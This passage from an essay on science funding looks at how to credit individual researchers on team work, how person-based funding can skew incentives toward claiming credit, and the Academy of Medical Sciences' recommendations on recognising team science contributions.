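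If several people independently credit Dufour with important choices on at least two of the three papers, and the new group can afford the experiments it plans, three years' support is a reasonable bet. If they say that Dufour explained other people's findings very well but don't recall Dufour choosing a problem, Dufour might do better in a group led by someone else. If nobody will talk, a trial grant is safer than relying on the papers.

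### What happens when money follows credit?

Researchers will adapt to whatever funders reward. Suppose Castro can spend a month rescuing Brandt's project. The rescue would add 10 units of value but earn Castro only 1 unit of credit. Castro could instead write a small solo paper worth 4 units and get credit for all of it. A funder who chooses people by credit gives Castro a reason to write the paper, and if Castro does, research loses 6 units of value. People may also compete to present the work or insist on leading projects that someone else would lead better.

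An Academy of Medical Sciences working group consulted UK researchers, funders, employers and publishers for *Improving recognition of team science contributions in biomedical research careers* (2016). It concluded that the likely lack of recognition was the main obstacle to taking part in team science. Specialists in areas such as imaging and statistics often contribute to many projects without a clear career path.

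Defenders of person-based funding can reply that project grants also reward visible leaders. The working group found that evaluators focus on first and last authorship and on whether someone has been a grant's lead investigator. Similarly, Nintil guesses that NIH's decisions might be 80% about the project and 20% about the person. Returning to project grants would therefore not remove the incentive to seek credit. But person-based funding may strengthen that incentive, because the reward can last much longer. Nintil puts the median support for a Howard Hughes investigator at 16 years.

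The Academy of Medical Sciences recommends that funders stop requiring a lead investigator on team grants and list everyone as a co-applicant, with a statement of what each will contribute. It also advises teams to record contributions as the work proceeds, before anyone knows which ones will bring credit. Funders could also ask every candidate whose advice most changed their work. If several teams name the same person, that person may have excellent judgement even if they have few first-author papers. Friends could agree to name each other, so the funder should also ask which decision the advice changed and check the answer with someone else on the project.
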